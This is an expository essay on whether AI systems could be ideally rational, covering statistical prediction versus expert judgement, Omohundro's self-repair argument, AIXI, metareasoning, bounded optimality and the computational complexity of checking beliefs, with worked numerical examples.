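In 1954 the American psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed research on two ways of predicting outcomes such as how well a student will do or whether a prisoner on parole will reoffend. An expert can study the case and form a judgement, or a clerk can put a few facts into a fixed formula. Meehl found about twenty studies that compared the two. In all but one, the formula did about as well as the experts or better.

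William Grove and colleagues repeated the comparison in 2000 with 136 studies, mostly from medicine, psychology and education. The experts were clearly more accurate in only 8. In about half of the other 128, the formula was clearly more accurate, and in the rest the two did about equally well. On average, the formulas were about 10 per cent more accurate. The counts depend on the method of analysis, and under some methods the experts were clearly more accurate in up to 16 per cent of the studies.

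A large advantage of formulas is that they always give the same answer to the same case. Kahneman came to think that this consistency mattered at least as much as freedom from bias. In *Noise* (2021), he, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein describe an insurance company that had its underwriters set premiums for identical cases. Its executives expected two underwriters to differ by about 10 per cent, but the typical difference was 55 per cent, as when one sets a premium of €7,250 and the other €12,750.

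This kind of noise corresponds to the variance in the café example, and it adds to squared error just as bias does. Suppose an interviewer's predictions of exam marks are 3 points too high on average and vary from day to day with a standard deviation of 10 points. Apart from the uncertainty nobody can remove, his expected squared error is 3² + 10² = 109. A formula that always predicts 8 points too high has a squared error of 8² = 64, so it does better despite being much more biased. Once somebody notices the bias, they can correct it by subtracting 8 points from every prediction.

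At a 2017 conference on the economics of AI, Kahneman recommended replacing people with algorithms wherever possible, because even a mediocre algorithm gains a lot by removing the noise in human judgment. He also predicted that robots would eventually be wiser than people because they would take a broader view of their choices, and he doubted that people could do much that computers would not eventually do as well.

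The evidence from formulas doesn't show that a machine with human-level cognitive abilities could be free of human irrationality. In the studies that Meehl and Grove reviewed, people had already decided what to predict, picked the relevant facts and turned them into numbers. A formula given the number 400 produces the same result whether somebody described it as deaths or as lives not saved, because the description isn't part of its input. A machine that had to read the case file itself would be exposed to the wording, which could affect its answer.

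Meehl himself gave an example of what a formula can miss. A formula predicts with 90 per cent confidence that a certain professor will go to the cinema tonight, but we then learn that he has just broken his leg. Anybody can see that this changes the prediction, but the formula doesn't include broken legs. Experts tend to see too many such exceptions, and when they are allowed to overrule a formula they usually make its predictions worse. But a broadly able machine would need to recognise the real exceptions, and nobody can list them all in advance.

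The formulas are also heuristics in the sense used here, since they ignore most of what is known about a case. Their success shows that a machine's heuristics can beat an expert's judgement on a well-defined question, but it is not evidence that a machine could manage without heuristics.

### Agents that repair themselves

Designers might not have to find every flaw if the machine did it for them. In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2008) argued that almost any sufficiently advanced AI would try to make itself rational, because its inconsistencies would get in the way of its goals. In *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), a talk based on the paper, he gave an example of such an inconsistency, in which somebody prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis.

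Suppose someone prefers New York to Chicago, Memphis to New York and Chicago to Memphis, and will pay $10 for any move to a city she prefers. If she starts in Chicago, she will move to New York, then to Memphis, and end up back in Chicago with $30 less. With $1,200, she can do this 40 times before her money runs out. Philosophers call this a money pump, because anybody who sells her the tickets can keep pumping money out of her.

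Competition removes only the weaknesses that rivals have found. Omohundro thinks that an AI able to examine and change its own program would also look for weaknesses that nobody had exploited yet. It would remove them all "if it is not too expensive in terms of resources". Without that resource limit, its choices would eventually satisfy the expected-utility axioms.

In *Autonomous systems will be approximately rational* (2013), Omohundro attributed the same motive to designers. Lives depend on a missile-defence system, so its designers will want it to maximise expected utility as nearly as possible. This version of the argument doesn't require a machine that can rewrite itself. But a missile-defence system has a single, agreed purpose, and it is harder to say what designers should make consistent in a machine that has to do everything people do.

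In *AI prediction case study 5*, Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh accept that an AI could develop in this way but doubt that it is as likely as Omohundro thinks. One reason is that an agent may be exploitable in theory without losing much in practice. People buy overpriced extended warranties, but they rarely keep paying for a series of trades that returns them to where they started. If an inconsistency costs an agent $30 a year and removing it would take $5,000 worth of computing, fixing it would take more than 160 years to pay for itself.

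Repairing irrationality can also be dangerous. An agent whose preferences are scattered through its program might try to combine them into a single utility function and leave something out. It would then pursue the incomplete function without restraint, and the omission would matter more as the agent grew more powerful. An agent that understands itself poorly could reasonably decide not to take the risk. There may also be groups whose members all do better by agreeing not to each maximise their own utility.

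Omohundro's argument also depends on the agent judging its own repairs well. Das (2022), in *Rationality in current era*, surveys work on agents that modify themselves to increase their utility. Self-modification does not harm perfectly rational agents, but when agents choose imperfectly or misperceive their surroundings, their performance can fall exponentially as they keep modifying themselves. For example, an overconfident agent is likely to overestimate how well its plan to correct its overconfidence will work.

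### The dispute over coherence theorems

Omohundro gives the argument a mathematical basis. He takes von Neumann and Morgenstern's expected utility theorem to imply that any agent that doesn't act as an expected-utility maximiser is open to exploitation. The philosopher Elliott Thornley denies this in "There are no coherence theorems". The theorem establishes that an agent whose preferences satisfy the axioms can be described as maximising expected utility, but it doesn't cover exploitation. Omohundro's conclusion also requires showing that breaking each axiom exposes the agent to a sure loss, and Thornley argues that this fails for the axiom that an agent must be able to compare any two options.

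A woman with a teaching job that pays €40,000 is offered a place in an orchestra and can't say which job is better. She also couldn't rank the orchestra against the same teaching job at €39,000, although she prefers the higher salary. Her inability to rank them doesn't mean the jobs are equally good. If the orchestra were exactly as good as both versions of the teaching job, those two versions would have to be exactly as good as each other.

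She can avoid being exploited, without ranking the two careers, if she never takes an option that is worse than one she has already turned down. Without this rule, since she doesn't prefer her present job teaching at €40,000 to the orchestra, she may agree to switch, and then agree to switch again to teaching at €39,000. She would have lost €1,000 a year for nothing. With the rule, she may still move to the orchestra, but she will then refuse to teach for €39,000, because she has already given up teaching at €40,000. No series of offers can leave her with something worse than she could have had.

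The rule requires her to remember what she has turned down. It also makes her choices depend on her past, so a musician who had never held the better-paid teaching job might accept the €39,000. Neither drawback amounts to a sure loss, though.

Armstrong and his co-authors point out that any series of decisions maximises some utility function if the function is complicated enough. The traveller who pays $30 to end up back in Chicago may enjoy round trips. To call her irrational, we have to assume that she cares only about her money and which city she is in, an assumption that doesn't follow from the theorem.

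The dispute continues. "A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem", a reply by John Wentworth and David Lorell listed in LessWrong's *Coherence Arguments* index, offers a result for a deliberately simple setting. Thornley's example also doesn't justify every kind of incoherence. Somebody who pays to switch programmes on hearing "200 will be saved", and pays to switch back on hearing "400 will die", loses money however complicated his preferences are, unless he actually cares about the wording. So a self-repairing machine would have good reason to get rid of circular preferences and costly framing effects, but much less reason to adopt all the axioms.

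### AIXI, an ideal agent defined exactly

Suppose that repairs cost nothing and computing power were unlimited. The computer scientist Marcus Hutter described one such ideal agent in 2000, and called it AIXI. It acts in rounds. In round $k$ it takes an action $a_k$, then receives an observation $o_k$ and a reward $r_k$, which is a number. It tries to collect as much reward as possible by the final round, $m$. Its choice in round $k$ is

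$$a_k = \arg\max_{a_k}\sum_{o_k r_k}\cdots\max_{a_m}\sum_{o_m r_m}\,(r_k+\cdots+r_m)\sum_{q\,:\,U(q,\,a_1\ldots a_m)\,=\,o_1r_1\ldots o_mr_m} 2^{-\ell(q)}.$$

The formula is easiest to read from the right. $U$ is a universal computer, which can run any program, and each program $q$ is a theory of how the world responds to the agent's actions. AIXI keeps only the programs that reproduce everything it has seen so far. It gives a program of $\ell(q)$ bits the weight $2^{-\ell(q)}$, so each extra bit halves the weight and simpler theories count for more. For every possible future, it multiplies the total reward by the combined weight of the programs that predict that future. The sums add these products over the world's possible responses, and each "max" means the agent will pick the best action at that step. AIXI takes the action with the highest result.

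Suppose only two programs fit the evidence, one of 10 bits and one of 13. The shorter one has $2^3 = 8$ times the weight of the longer one. There is one round left, and AIXI can press either of two buttons. The left button gives a reward of 1 if the shorter program is right, and the right button gives a reward of 10 if the longer program is right. Otherwise the reward is 0. Multiplying weight by reward gives 8 × 1 = 8 for the left button and 1 × 10 = 10 for the right, so AIXI presses the right button, even though it assigns the shorter program a higher probability.

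AIXI has no built-in knowledge of chess, language or anything else, and it needs none because its theories include every computable world. Its choices are coherent by definition, since it maximises expected reward using fixed weights on those theories. Nothing in the definition refers to stereotypes, wording or stray numbers. As a mathematical object, then, an agent can be completely general without the mechanisms that produce human biases.

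Nobody can build AIXI, however. To determine which theories fit the evidence, it would have to run every program and check its output. Some programs run forever without producing the next observation, and Turing proved in 1936 that no general procedure can identify all the programs that never finish. A program that has produced nothing for a year may still produce the right output tomorrow. Running more programs for longer lets us add up more of the weights, but we never know how much of the total is missing.

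Hutter also defined a computable version, which considers only agents whose programs have at most $l$ bits and use at most $t$ steps in each round. The computation it needs per round grows like $t \cdot 2^l$. With $l = 100$, about as much information as a dozen letters of text, $2^l$ is around 10³⁰.

AIXI has a problem that even unlimited computing power would not solve. The length of a program depends on the programming language, so the choice of $U$ determines which theories count as simple. When an agent only predicts a sequence, this choice makes little difference in the long run, because the evidence eventually outweighs it. But AIXI's actions determine what evidence it gets. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015), Jan Leike and Hutter showed that the agent may never recover from a bad choice of $U$.

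Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the agent gets 0.1 in every round it sits still. Its prior, the set of probabilities it starts with, gives a 99 per cent chance that any other action means zero reward for ever after, and a 1 per cent chance that getting up brings a reward of 1 in every round. The expected reward for getting up is 0.01 × 1 = 0.01 a round, which is less than the 0.1 for sitting still. So the agent sits still for ever, because sitting still teaches it nothing about what would happen if it got up. Leike and Hutter proved that a suitable prior can make AIXI imitate practically any computable way of behaving, as long as that behaviour keeps earning some reward.

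They also examined the claim that AIXI is Pareto optimal, meaning that no other agent does at least as well in every world and better in some. The claim is true, but they showed that every way of behaving, even the most foolish, is Pareto optimal across all computable worlds. AIXI is therefore optimal only relative to its prior. An agent that does nothing can satisfy the expected-utility axioms perfectly, so making a machine coherent wouldn't by itself make it capable.

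### Bounded, but more rational than people

Marwala (2018), in *The limit of artificial intelligence*, takes a position between perfect rationality and Simon's pessimism. He argues that machines can be more rational than people but can never be fully rational, because they have incomplete data, their models of the world are always wrong in some respect, and they usually can't tell whether they have found the best option.

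Marwala explains the last point with the mathematical distinction between convex and non-convex problems. A climber in thick fog who keeps going up will reach the top of a single smooth hill, which is like a convex problem, but may end on a minor peak in a mountain range, which is like a non-convex one. He holds that most practical problems are non-convex, and that nobody can ever know whether they have found the best solution to such a problem.

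A search can sometimes find the best solution without checking every possibility. In 2006, a team of mathematicians found the shortest route through 85,900 points on a computer chip and proved that no shorter one exists. There were far too many possible routes to check one by one, but the team could rule out huge groups at once, much as alpha-beta pruning does in chess. However, these methods depend on the structure of the problem, and for many problems they would take far too long.

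He claims that a wrong model can't lead to a rational decision, but he overlooks cases like the forecaster with the faulty barometer, who was wrong without being irrational.

Marwala also argues that human senses and brains can't cope with 10,000 variables at once, because evolution never equipped them to, whereas computers keep getting faster. He calls the result "flexibly-bounded rationality", because technology keeps expanding its limits. More speed helps when computation is the obstacle, but on the hardest problems even a large increase helps only a little. If a computer can check every combination of 50 yes-or-no variables in a day, a computer 1,000 times as fast can do so for only about 60 in the same time. Extra speed doesn't help when the obstacle is missing information, as it was for the man who misjudged the market when selling his house.

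Marwala also counts risk aversion among the human failings that a machine need not share. But risk aversion can be rational under expected utility theory, because someone who values each extra euro less than the last should turn down some gambles that are favourable on average. People are not always risk-averse either, since 78 per cent of those who read about deaths in the disease problem chose the gamble. The failing there was that the choice depended on the wording, which faster hardware alone doesn't fix.

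Das notes that the argument for more rational machines lacks a rigorous proof. Faster computers make it plausible that machines can search through more options than people. Marwala also suggests that a program could, in theory, collect all the relevant information from the internet, but he describes a trade-off between the amount of information a model uses and its accuracy. None of this establishes that machines will be more coherent or free of human biases. In a later paper, *Relative rationality* (2019), Marwala says that machines trained on data from subjective people become subjective too. For example, if the asking price of a house sways professional appraisers, a machine that learns to match their valuations will also learn to follow the asking price. More data and a faster computer will only make it match them more closely.

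## The view that a machine would have limits of its own

On a third view, every real agent is limited, as Simon argued, but a machine's limits differ from a person's, so its errors will differ too. A computer has its own speed, memory and store of experience, and the shortcuts that suit it may not suit a brain. Defenders of this view compare a machine with the best program that the same hardware could run. They think it pointless to ask whether it always picks the action with the highest expected utility, because no machine could. Their standard grew out of earlier attempts to include the time and computation that thinking takes in the theory of choice.

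### The cost of thinking

In 1971 the statistician I. J. Good distinguished perfect rationality, which he called Type I, from Type II rationality, which is maximising expected utility after subtracting the cost of deliberation. Savage's gambler, who has to bet on a remote digit of π, falls short of Type I rationality if he guesses, but guessing is rational in the Type II sense if calculating the digit would cost more than he could win.

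Horvitz (1987), in *Reasoning about Beliefs and Actions under Computational Resource Constraints*, applied Good's idea to computer programs, with medical diagnosis as his main example. He split the value of running a program into the value of the action it leads to and the loss from computing it, which comes mostly from delay. Suppose an extra hour of computing raises the chance of choosing the right treatment from 80 to 90 per cent, but the delay cuts a correctly treated patient's chance of recovery from 95 to 80 per cent. If only the right treatment works, the patient has a 76 per cent chance of recovery with the quick answer (0.80 × 0.95) and 72 per cent with the slower one (0.90 × 0.80). Horvitz wrote that resource constraints "can convert the strictest formalists into admirers of heuristics". But he was wary of simple satisficing rules, which he thought could lose a lot of value when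 the stakes were high.

Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald developed a way for a program to choose its own computations one at a time. They called it metareasoning, meaning reasoning about reasoning. It depends on the value of a computation, which *Learning to select computations* (2017) defines as the expected improvement in the decision minus the cost of computing. For a single computation $c$, that is

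$$\text{VOC}(c) = E\big[\max_a U(a \mid b')\big] - \max_a U(a \mid b) - \text{cost}(c).$$

Here $b$ is the program's current beliefs, $b'$ is its beliefs after the computation, and $U(a \mid b)$ is the expected utility of action $a$ given beliefs $b$. Because $b'$ isn't known in advance, the program averages over the possible results. The full definition also counts the benefits of any further computations and the resources they use. When no computation has a positive value, the program should stop and act. Liu (1999), in *Rational Metareasoning, Chapter 3*, explains that a computation can fail this test either because its benefits don't justify the resources it uses or because it can't change the decision.

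Suppose a program is playing a game for €100 and can make a safe move or one it has never tried. It has the correct figure for the safe move's chance of winning, which is 50 per cent. For the untried move, it treats every chance of winning from 0 to 100 per cent as equally likely. For €1 it can simulate the rest of the game after the untried move. Under that assumption, if the untried move wins $w$ of $n$ simulations, its chance of winning is $(w+1)/(n+2)$.

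Without simulating, the program can expect €50. The first simulation is equally likely to be a win, which raises the new move's estimated chance of winning to ⅔, or a loss, which lowers it to ⅓. After a win the program would play the new move and expect €66.67, and after a loss it would play the safe move and expect €50. The average is €58.33, so the simulation raises the expected winnings by €8.33 and costs €1.

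If the first simulation is a win, one more simulation can't change the decision, because a loss would only bring the new move level with the safe one. Two losses would lower the new move's estimated chance of winning to ⅖, and switching to the safe move would then gain €10. The chance of two losses is ⅓ × ½ = ⅙, so the option of running two more simulations is worth €1.67. The program should continue, because this option costs only €1.33 on average, as the third simulation is needed only if the second is a loss.

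If the second simulation is also a win, the new move's chance rises to ¾. The program would then switch only after three straight losses. The chance of that is 1 in 20 and switching would gain €7.14, so the possibility of switching is worth about 36 cents. That is less than the price of one simulation, so the program should stop simulating and make its move. Working through the other cases shows that it should stop when wins and losses differ by two, or after five simulations. A program that follows this rule runs 2.8 simulations on average and earns an expected €57.68 after paying for them.

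A program that looked only one simulation ahead would have stopped after the first win. *Selecting Computations* (2014) proves that this short-sighted rule can stop too early but never goes on too long, since the best rule also continues wherever the short-sighted one does. The paper also proves that the best rule does, on average, no more computations than the value of perfect information divided by the cost of one computation. A player who knew the new move's exact chance of winning would choose it half the time. In those cases it would win 75 per cent of games on average, so the player could expect €62.50 overall. Perfect information is therefore worth €12.50, and at €1 a simulation the program should run no more than 12.5 simulations on average.

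*Search as Computation Allocation* (2026) extends this treatment to search procedures generally. At each step, the program either performs another computation or stops. It may incur a penalty for every computation, as in the game above, or have a fixed budget. In exact search, it may stop only once it has certified its answer. Running alpha-beta pruning to the end of a chess game would be an exact search, but it would take so much computation that programs usually accept a penalty or a budget instead.

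### Programs that can stop at any time

Metareasoning works best with a procedure that has a usable answer ready whenever time runs out. Horvitz called such procedures flexible, but most researchers now use Thomas Dean and Mark Boddy's term, anytime algorithms. An anytime route planner finds some route at once and keeps replacing it with shorter ones, so a driver who has to turn now can follow the best route found so far without waiting for the shortest one.

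Horvitz wanted these procedures to have three properties. A little less time should make the answer only a little worse, more time should never make it worse, and enough time should produce the best answer. He accepted that such a procedure would usually take longer to finish than one that gives only a final answer, because producing intermediate answers takes extra work.

Chess programs get the same effect by searching one move ahead, then two, then three, and keeping the best move from the last completed search. *Bounded Conditioning*, by Horvitz, Suermondt and Cooper, describes an anytime method for calculating upper and lower limits on a probability, which move closer together as the computation continues. Suppose a doctor should treat a patient if the chance of a disease is above 30 per cent. After one second the limits are 10 and 80 per cent, and after ten seconds they are 40 and 60.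 The program can stop there, because the doctor should treat the patient at any probability between 40 and 60 per cent.

### The best program for a given machine

Metareasoning still asks what an agent should do, or think about, in each particular case. Russell and Subramanian (1995), in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, thought that this was the wrong thing to optimise. They compared four standards that a designer might set, which a computer playing tournament chess can illustrate:

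- Perfect rationality: every move maximises the computer's expected score. No computer can manage this, because working out the move uses up time on the clock.
- Calculative rationality: the computer would eventually find the right move, but it may take 10⁵⁰ times too long and lose on time.
- Metalevel rationality: before each move, the computer does whichever calculations lead to the best choice within the time limit. This is Good's Type II rationality, as Russell and Subramanian read him. Working out which calculations those are also takes time, and is often harder than the chess problem itself.
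- Bounded optimality: the computer runs the program that scores best, on average, of all the programs it could run.

Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi report a version of the list, from Russell's textbook with Peter Norvig, that replaces the metalevel standard with Simon's bounded rationality. A boundedly rational chess computer would satisfice, meaning it would play the first move it found that was good enough. It could never score better on average than a bounded-optimal program on the same machine, because a bounded-optimal program is the best of all the programs the machine can run, including the satisficing one. If satisficing is the best use of that machine, the bounded-optimal program will satisfice too.

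Russell (2017) argues in *Defining Intelligence* that the idea of a rational action makes no sense for a limited agent, because defining one would mean saying what the agent should do when it can't work out what to do. A designer can sensibly ask how to set up the agent so that it does best on average.

Russell and Subramanian define the bounded-optimal program as

$$l_{\text{opt}} = \arg\max_{l \in \mathcal{L}_M} V(l, M, \mathbf{E}), \qquad V(l, M, \mathbf{E}) = \sum_{E \in \mathbf{E}} p(E)\, U\big(\text{effects}(\text{Agent}(l, M), E)\big).$$

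$M$ is the machine, $\mathcal{L}_M$ is the set of all programs it can run, and $l$ is one of those programs. $\mathbf{E}$ is the set of environments the machine might be in, and $p(E)$ is the probability of each environment $E$. $\text{Agent}(l, M)$ is the machine's behaviour when it runs $l$, including all its delays. "Effects" means everything that then happens in $E$, and $U$ is how much that history is worth to the designer. $V$ is the program's average $U$ across environments, weighted by their probabilities, and "arg max" selects the program with the highest $V$.

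A finite machine always has a best program, because it can hold only finitely many. Eight megabytes of memory can hold any of $2^{2^{26}}$ programs, a number with about 20 million digits. Most of them don't play legal chess, but at least one plays it as well as any program on that computer can.

Comparing programs rather than actions can also change what counts as rational. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each of two players gains by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. Suppose they know they will play 100 rounds. Perfectly rational players will betray each other in the last round, so they have nothing to lose by doing so in the 99th, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Russell and Subramanian cite a 1985 theorem by Abraham Neyman, which shows that programs with limited memory can cooperate in almost every round,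 and so do better than two perfectly rational players. In the simplest case, a program has too little memory to count the rounds, so it can't plan to betray its partner in the last one.

### Sorting the mail

Russell and Subramanian's worked example is a machine that sorts mail. It reads the postcode on each letter and has to send the letter to a bin, or reject it, before the next one arrives. The arrival times are unpredictable. The machine has several reading programs, and the slower ones are more accurate.

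Suppose the machine has only two readers. The quick one takes 1 second and is right half the time, while the careful one takes 4 seconds and is right 90 per cent of the time. The next letter is equally likely to arrive at any moment in the following 10 seconds. Used alone, the quick reader finishes in time for 90 per cent of letters and sorts 45 per cent correctly. The careful one finishes in time for 60 per cent and sorts 54 per cent correctly. The machine can also run the quick reader first and then the careful one, and use the best answer it has when the next letter arrives. It then has only the quick answer for 40 per cent of letters and the careful answer for 50 per cent, so it sorts 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.65, or 65 per cent, correctly.

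Different timing would require a different program. If the next letter always came after exactly 4 seconds, running the quick reader first would leave the careful one a second too little to finish. Russell and Subramanian prove that with a known deadline, the best program always runs only the most accurate reader that finishes in time.

In their simulation, the machine could choose from 40 neural networks with different running times. At about six letters a minute, the busiest rate worth running, the best sequence of networks did about 7 per cent better than the best single network on the same hardware. When arrival times became more irregular, the sequence's performance hardly changed, and it still did better than the best single network.

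The two-reader machine makes many errors even when it runs the best possible program. Of every 100 letters, it sends 25 to the wrong bin and rejects 10 that it had no time to read. A machine twice as fast, running the same program, sends 17.5 to the wrong bin and rejects 5. These errors depend on the speed of the hardware, the quality of the readers and the gaps between letters. The calculation does not include how people read postcodes, so there is no reason to expect the machine to fail on the letters that would confuse a postal worker.

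Designers rarely know in advance how accurate each reader will be. Russell and Subramanian show that designers can train the readers and estimate their accuracies from examples with little loss in performance. If each trained reader is within 1 percentage point of the best possible accuracy for its running time, and each accuracy estimate is within 2 points of the true value, the finished sorter is very likely to be within 1 + 2 × 2 = 5 points of the best.

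### Allowing for a faster machine

For anything much more complicated than a mail sorter, proving that a program is the very best becomes hopeless. Russell and Subramanian therefore define a looser standard, asymptotic bounded optimality. A program $l$ meets it if, on a machine some fixed number of times faster, it would do at least as well as any rival does on the original machine:

$$\exists k \;\; \forall l' \quad V(l, kM, \mathbf{E}) \ge V(l', M, \mathbf{E}).$$

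Here $l'$ is any rival program and $kM$ is the machine $M$ made $k$ times faster. The same $k$ has to work against every rival. This version compares average scores, and another compares worst-case scores in sufficiently complex environments.

The looser standard makes it possible to design for an unknown deadline. The machine runs the best programs for deadlines of 1, 2, 4 and 8 seconds, and so on, one after another. If the deadline turns out to be 5 seconds, the 8-second program is at least as good as anything designed for 5. Running every program up to and including that one takes 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 = 15 seconds, or 3.75 seconds on a machine four times as fast. Because each program runs for twice as long as the one before, a fourfold speed-up is enough for any deadline.

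A program that doesn't know its deadline needs a computer four times faster, which is a modest requirement. But the definition sets no upper limit on $k$, and Russell and Subramanian concede that they would not be happy with a program that needed an enormous one. A program that needs a computer a billion times faster to match its rivals is of little use today.

### Human limits and machine limits

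In *Understanding Human Intelligence through Human Limitations*, Griffiths (2020) traces much of human intelligence to three limits. People have little time to learn, a single brain of fixed capacity, and no way to copy the contents of one brain into another.

A person who lives to 100 gets fewer than 900,000 hours of experience, and has to learn some things much sooner. Someone who needed thousands of examples to recognise a tiger would be killed before seeing them all. To learn from a few examples, people need strong expectations about how the world works, which machine-learning researchers call inductive biases. Developers of machines can often collect more data instead. Griffiths calculates that a person would have to talk without a break for more than 5,000 years to produce as much text as was used to train GPT-3, a language model from 2020.

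The limit on computation explains why people break problems into stages. A Rubik's cube can be solved from any position in at most 20 moves, but finding them takes a gigantic table of stored solutions. The fastest human solvers use about 50 moves, but their methods fit in a short booklet and are very good given what a brain can remember and carry out. A machine with enough memory does not need the stages, which may be why Go experts have found some moves by AI systems alien and could not identify a goal that the moves served.

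Griffiths attributes teaching, language and institutions such as scientific journals partly to the third limit, on communication. Machines can share what they have learned much more directly than people can. If a tiger destroys one robot, all the others can learn of the danger from a copy of its records. When a problem is too big for one processor, engineers can add more. So Griffiths expects machines to lack some of the traits we associate with human intelligence, though he would still call them intelligent.

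Griffiths doesn't think the problems people and machines face are entirely separate. A space probe far from Earth has little power, a slow radio link and no time to wait for instructions, so he expects a good one to resemble a person in some respects. By the same reasoning, a machine that has to act on a few examples might jump to conclusions as people do. Machines without those constraints would have less reason to, but his argument is theoretical, and he doesn't test whether the human errors disappear in such machines.

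Copying a machine spreads its mistakes as well as what it has learned. Suppose 1,000 people answer a yes-or-no question independently, and each has a 40 per cent chance of being wrong. The majority will almost certainly be right. But if 1,000 copies of one machine use the same program and data, they will all give the same answer, so a vote among them adds nothing.

Pei Wang, a computer scientist at Temple University, defines intelligence as the capacity of an information-processing system to adapt to its environment while working with insufficient knowledge and resources. Such a system has a fixed processing capacity, has to respond in real time, and can meet tasks or evidence that nobody prepared it for. Its only guide is past experience, and the future may be different. In NARS, the reasoning program Wang designed on this principle, each belief has a confidence that rises with the amount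 of evidence but never reaches 100 per cent. With the usual setting, 20 observations give a confidence of 20/21, or about 95 per cent. After 20 white swans, the program will predict another white one, and if the next is black, it will have been wrong without having reasoned badly.

This definition excludes AIXI, which needs unlimited computing power, and the table that chess programs use to play seven-piece endings perfectly. It is therefore a poor argument that capable machines must make errors, because any machine with all the knowledge and time it needs doesn't count as intelligent. But a broadly capable machine would face the conditions Wang describes. It would meet problems before it had enough data or time to solve them, and unless it declined to answer, it would get some of them wrong. Such errors don't imply that its beliefs are incoherent or that it shares any human bias.

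### Deciding how long to think

All of this assumes that somebody can work out when to stop thinking, which itself takes thought. In the game above, it took several multiplications to show that a program should carry on after one win, and the advantage of carrying on was only about 33 cents. If the multiplications cost more than that, the program would have done better not to start them. But to know that in advance, it would have had to think about whether to do them, which also has a cost.

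In 1967 Savage wondered whether the theory of choice could allow for the time and effort that thinking takes. He suspected that the attempt would lead to a paradox, but could not prove it. The economist John Conlisk described the resulting regress in *Why Bounded Rationality?* (1996). Accounting for the time and effort needed to solve a problem produces a new and usually harder problem, which also takes time and effort to solve, and so on without end. An agent that had to solve the whole series before acting would never act, so it must stop at some level and choose that level without optimising.

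Barton Lipman, another economist, offered a mathematical answer in *How to Decide How to Decide How to...* (1991). He showed that one can sometimes describe an agent's problem so that it already includes every level of deciding how to decide, and adding another changes nothing. Economists can then model such an agent without contradiction, but this doesn't give the agent a way to find the solution with the time and memory it has.

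Russell and Subramanian avoid the regress by moving the optimisation out of the agent. A designer works out the stopping rule for the game once and builds it into the program. The program then only has to count its wins and losses, and stop when they differ by two or after five simulations. Evolution could have given animals stopping rules in a similar way, without any animal having to calculate them.

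This is a good reply for the agent, and it makes economic sense. Suppose a designer spends €10,000 working out a better rule that saves 10 cents per decision. The rule pays for itself after 100,000 decisions, which a popular program might make in a day. An agent that had to redo the analysis for each decision would never recover the cost.

The computer scientist Sanmay Das points out that bounded optimality is relative to the problems an agent can expect to face, and that it isn't obvious how the designer should choose them. For the game, the designer has to know what a simulation will cost. If the price falls from €1 to 10 cents, the program should keep simulating after two straight wins, but the built-in rule will make it stop. For a machine meant to do everything people do, nobody could list the environments in $\mathbf{E}$, let alone give each a probability.

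Das also argues that even with a complete list, finding the best program is usually intractable, meaning that the work grows too fast with the size of the problem. Horvitz expected this in 1987. He thought that checking for bounded optimality while a program was running could take more computation than the benefit justified, so designers would generally have to rely on partial analyses done beforehand.

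Evolution doesn't fill these gaps either. It has tested an enormous number of designs, but only by modifying existing ones, and only in past environments. Russell regards much of what people do as an accident of evolution, and sees no reason to assume that nature found the best way to configure a human brain.

A designer who can't find the best program has to settle for one that seems good enough, so satisficing also occurs at the design stage. Some of a real machine's errors will therefore come from what its designers failed to anticipate rather than from limits on its speed and memory, and a better program on the same hardware could have avoided them.

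## Can ideal rationality be computed?

Anyone who thinks a machine could be perfectly rational, or even coherent, has to explain how it would do the necessary calculations. Simon thought no real agent could do them. Computer scientists have since determined how fast the computation grows with the size of the problem for several of the tasks involved, such as checking that beliefs are consistent and revising them given new evidence.

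### Checking beliefs for consistency

A problem is tractable if a computer can solve it in a time that grows only polynomially with the problem's size, for instance with its square. A 200-item problem then takes four times as long as a 100-item one, but it would take about 10³⁰ times as long if the time doubled with each extra item.

The best-known problem that seems intractable is satisfiability, the problem of deciding whether a set of statements, built from simpler ones with "and", "or" and "not", could all be true together. For example, "Ann or Ben is coming", "Ann isn't coming" and "Ben isn't coming" can't all be true, although any two of them can. If somebody proposes a solution by saying which of the simple statements are true, a computer can quickly check it. Problems with this feature form a class called NP. In 1971 the computer scientist Stephen Cook showed how to rewrite any problem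 in NP as a satisfiability problem, so a fast method for satisfiability would solve every other problem in NP quickly too. Computer scientists call a problem NP-hard if a fast method for it would have this effect.

Nobody has found a fast method for an NP-hard problem or proved that there isn't one. The conjecture that none exists is called P ≠ NP, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computational Complexity Theory* notes that many people regard it as the most fundamental in theoretical computer science. The claims of intractability below depend on this conjecture or a closely related one.

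In *Minimal Rationality*, Cherniak (1981) asked how rational a creature has to be to count as having beliefs, and complained that philosophers had accepted a highly idealised standard. In a 1986 book with the same title, he imagined somebody whose beliefs are built from 138 independent statements. The obvious way to check them for consistency is a truth table, which has a row for every combination of true and false, so each added statement doubles the number of rows. With 138 statements, the table has 2¹³⁸ rows, or about 3.5 × 10⁴¹. Cherniak supposed that a computer could check each row in the time light takes to cross a proton, about 5.6 × 10⁻²⁴ seconds. Even at that speed, the whole table would take about 62 billion years, more than four times the age of the universe.

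Checking whether probabilities are coherent is at least as hard. If the same person gives each of his beliefs a probability of 100 per cent, these probabilities are coherent only if the beliefs could all be true together. So any method for checking coherence would also solve satisfiability.

People don't check all their beliefs against each other. Cherniak (1983) argued that philosophers should look at how human memory is organised, especially how it divides beliefs into compartments. Suppose the 138 statements fall into six compartments of 23, and the person checks only within each one. The six truth tables have about 50 million rows in total, which an ordinary computer can go through in seconds. But he will miss any contradiction between his beliefs about his work and his beliefs about his health if they are in different compartments. A machine that saved effort in the same way would miss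 such contradictions too.

### Hard problems with easy cases

A truth table is a very inefficient way to check most sets of beliefs for consistency. Suppose the 138 statements form a chain in which each implies the next, and somebody believes the first statement and all the implications but denies the last statement. We can find the contradiction by following the chain, which takes 137 steps.

Modern programs for satisfiability, called SAT solvers, exploit this kind of structure. A typical solver guesses that one statement is true and works out everything that follows directly. If it reaches a contradiction, it records which guesses caused it so that it never tries that combination again. It then goes back and changes one of them. Engineers routinely use these programs to check computer chip designs, in problems with hundreds of thousands, and sometimes millions, of variables.

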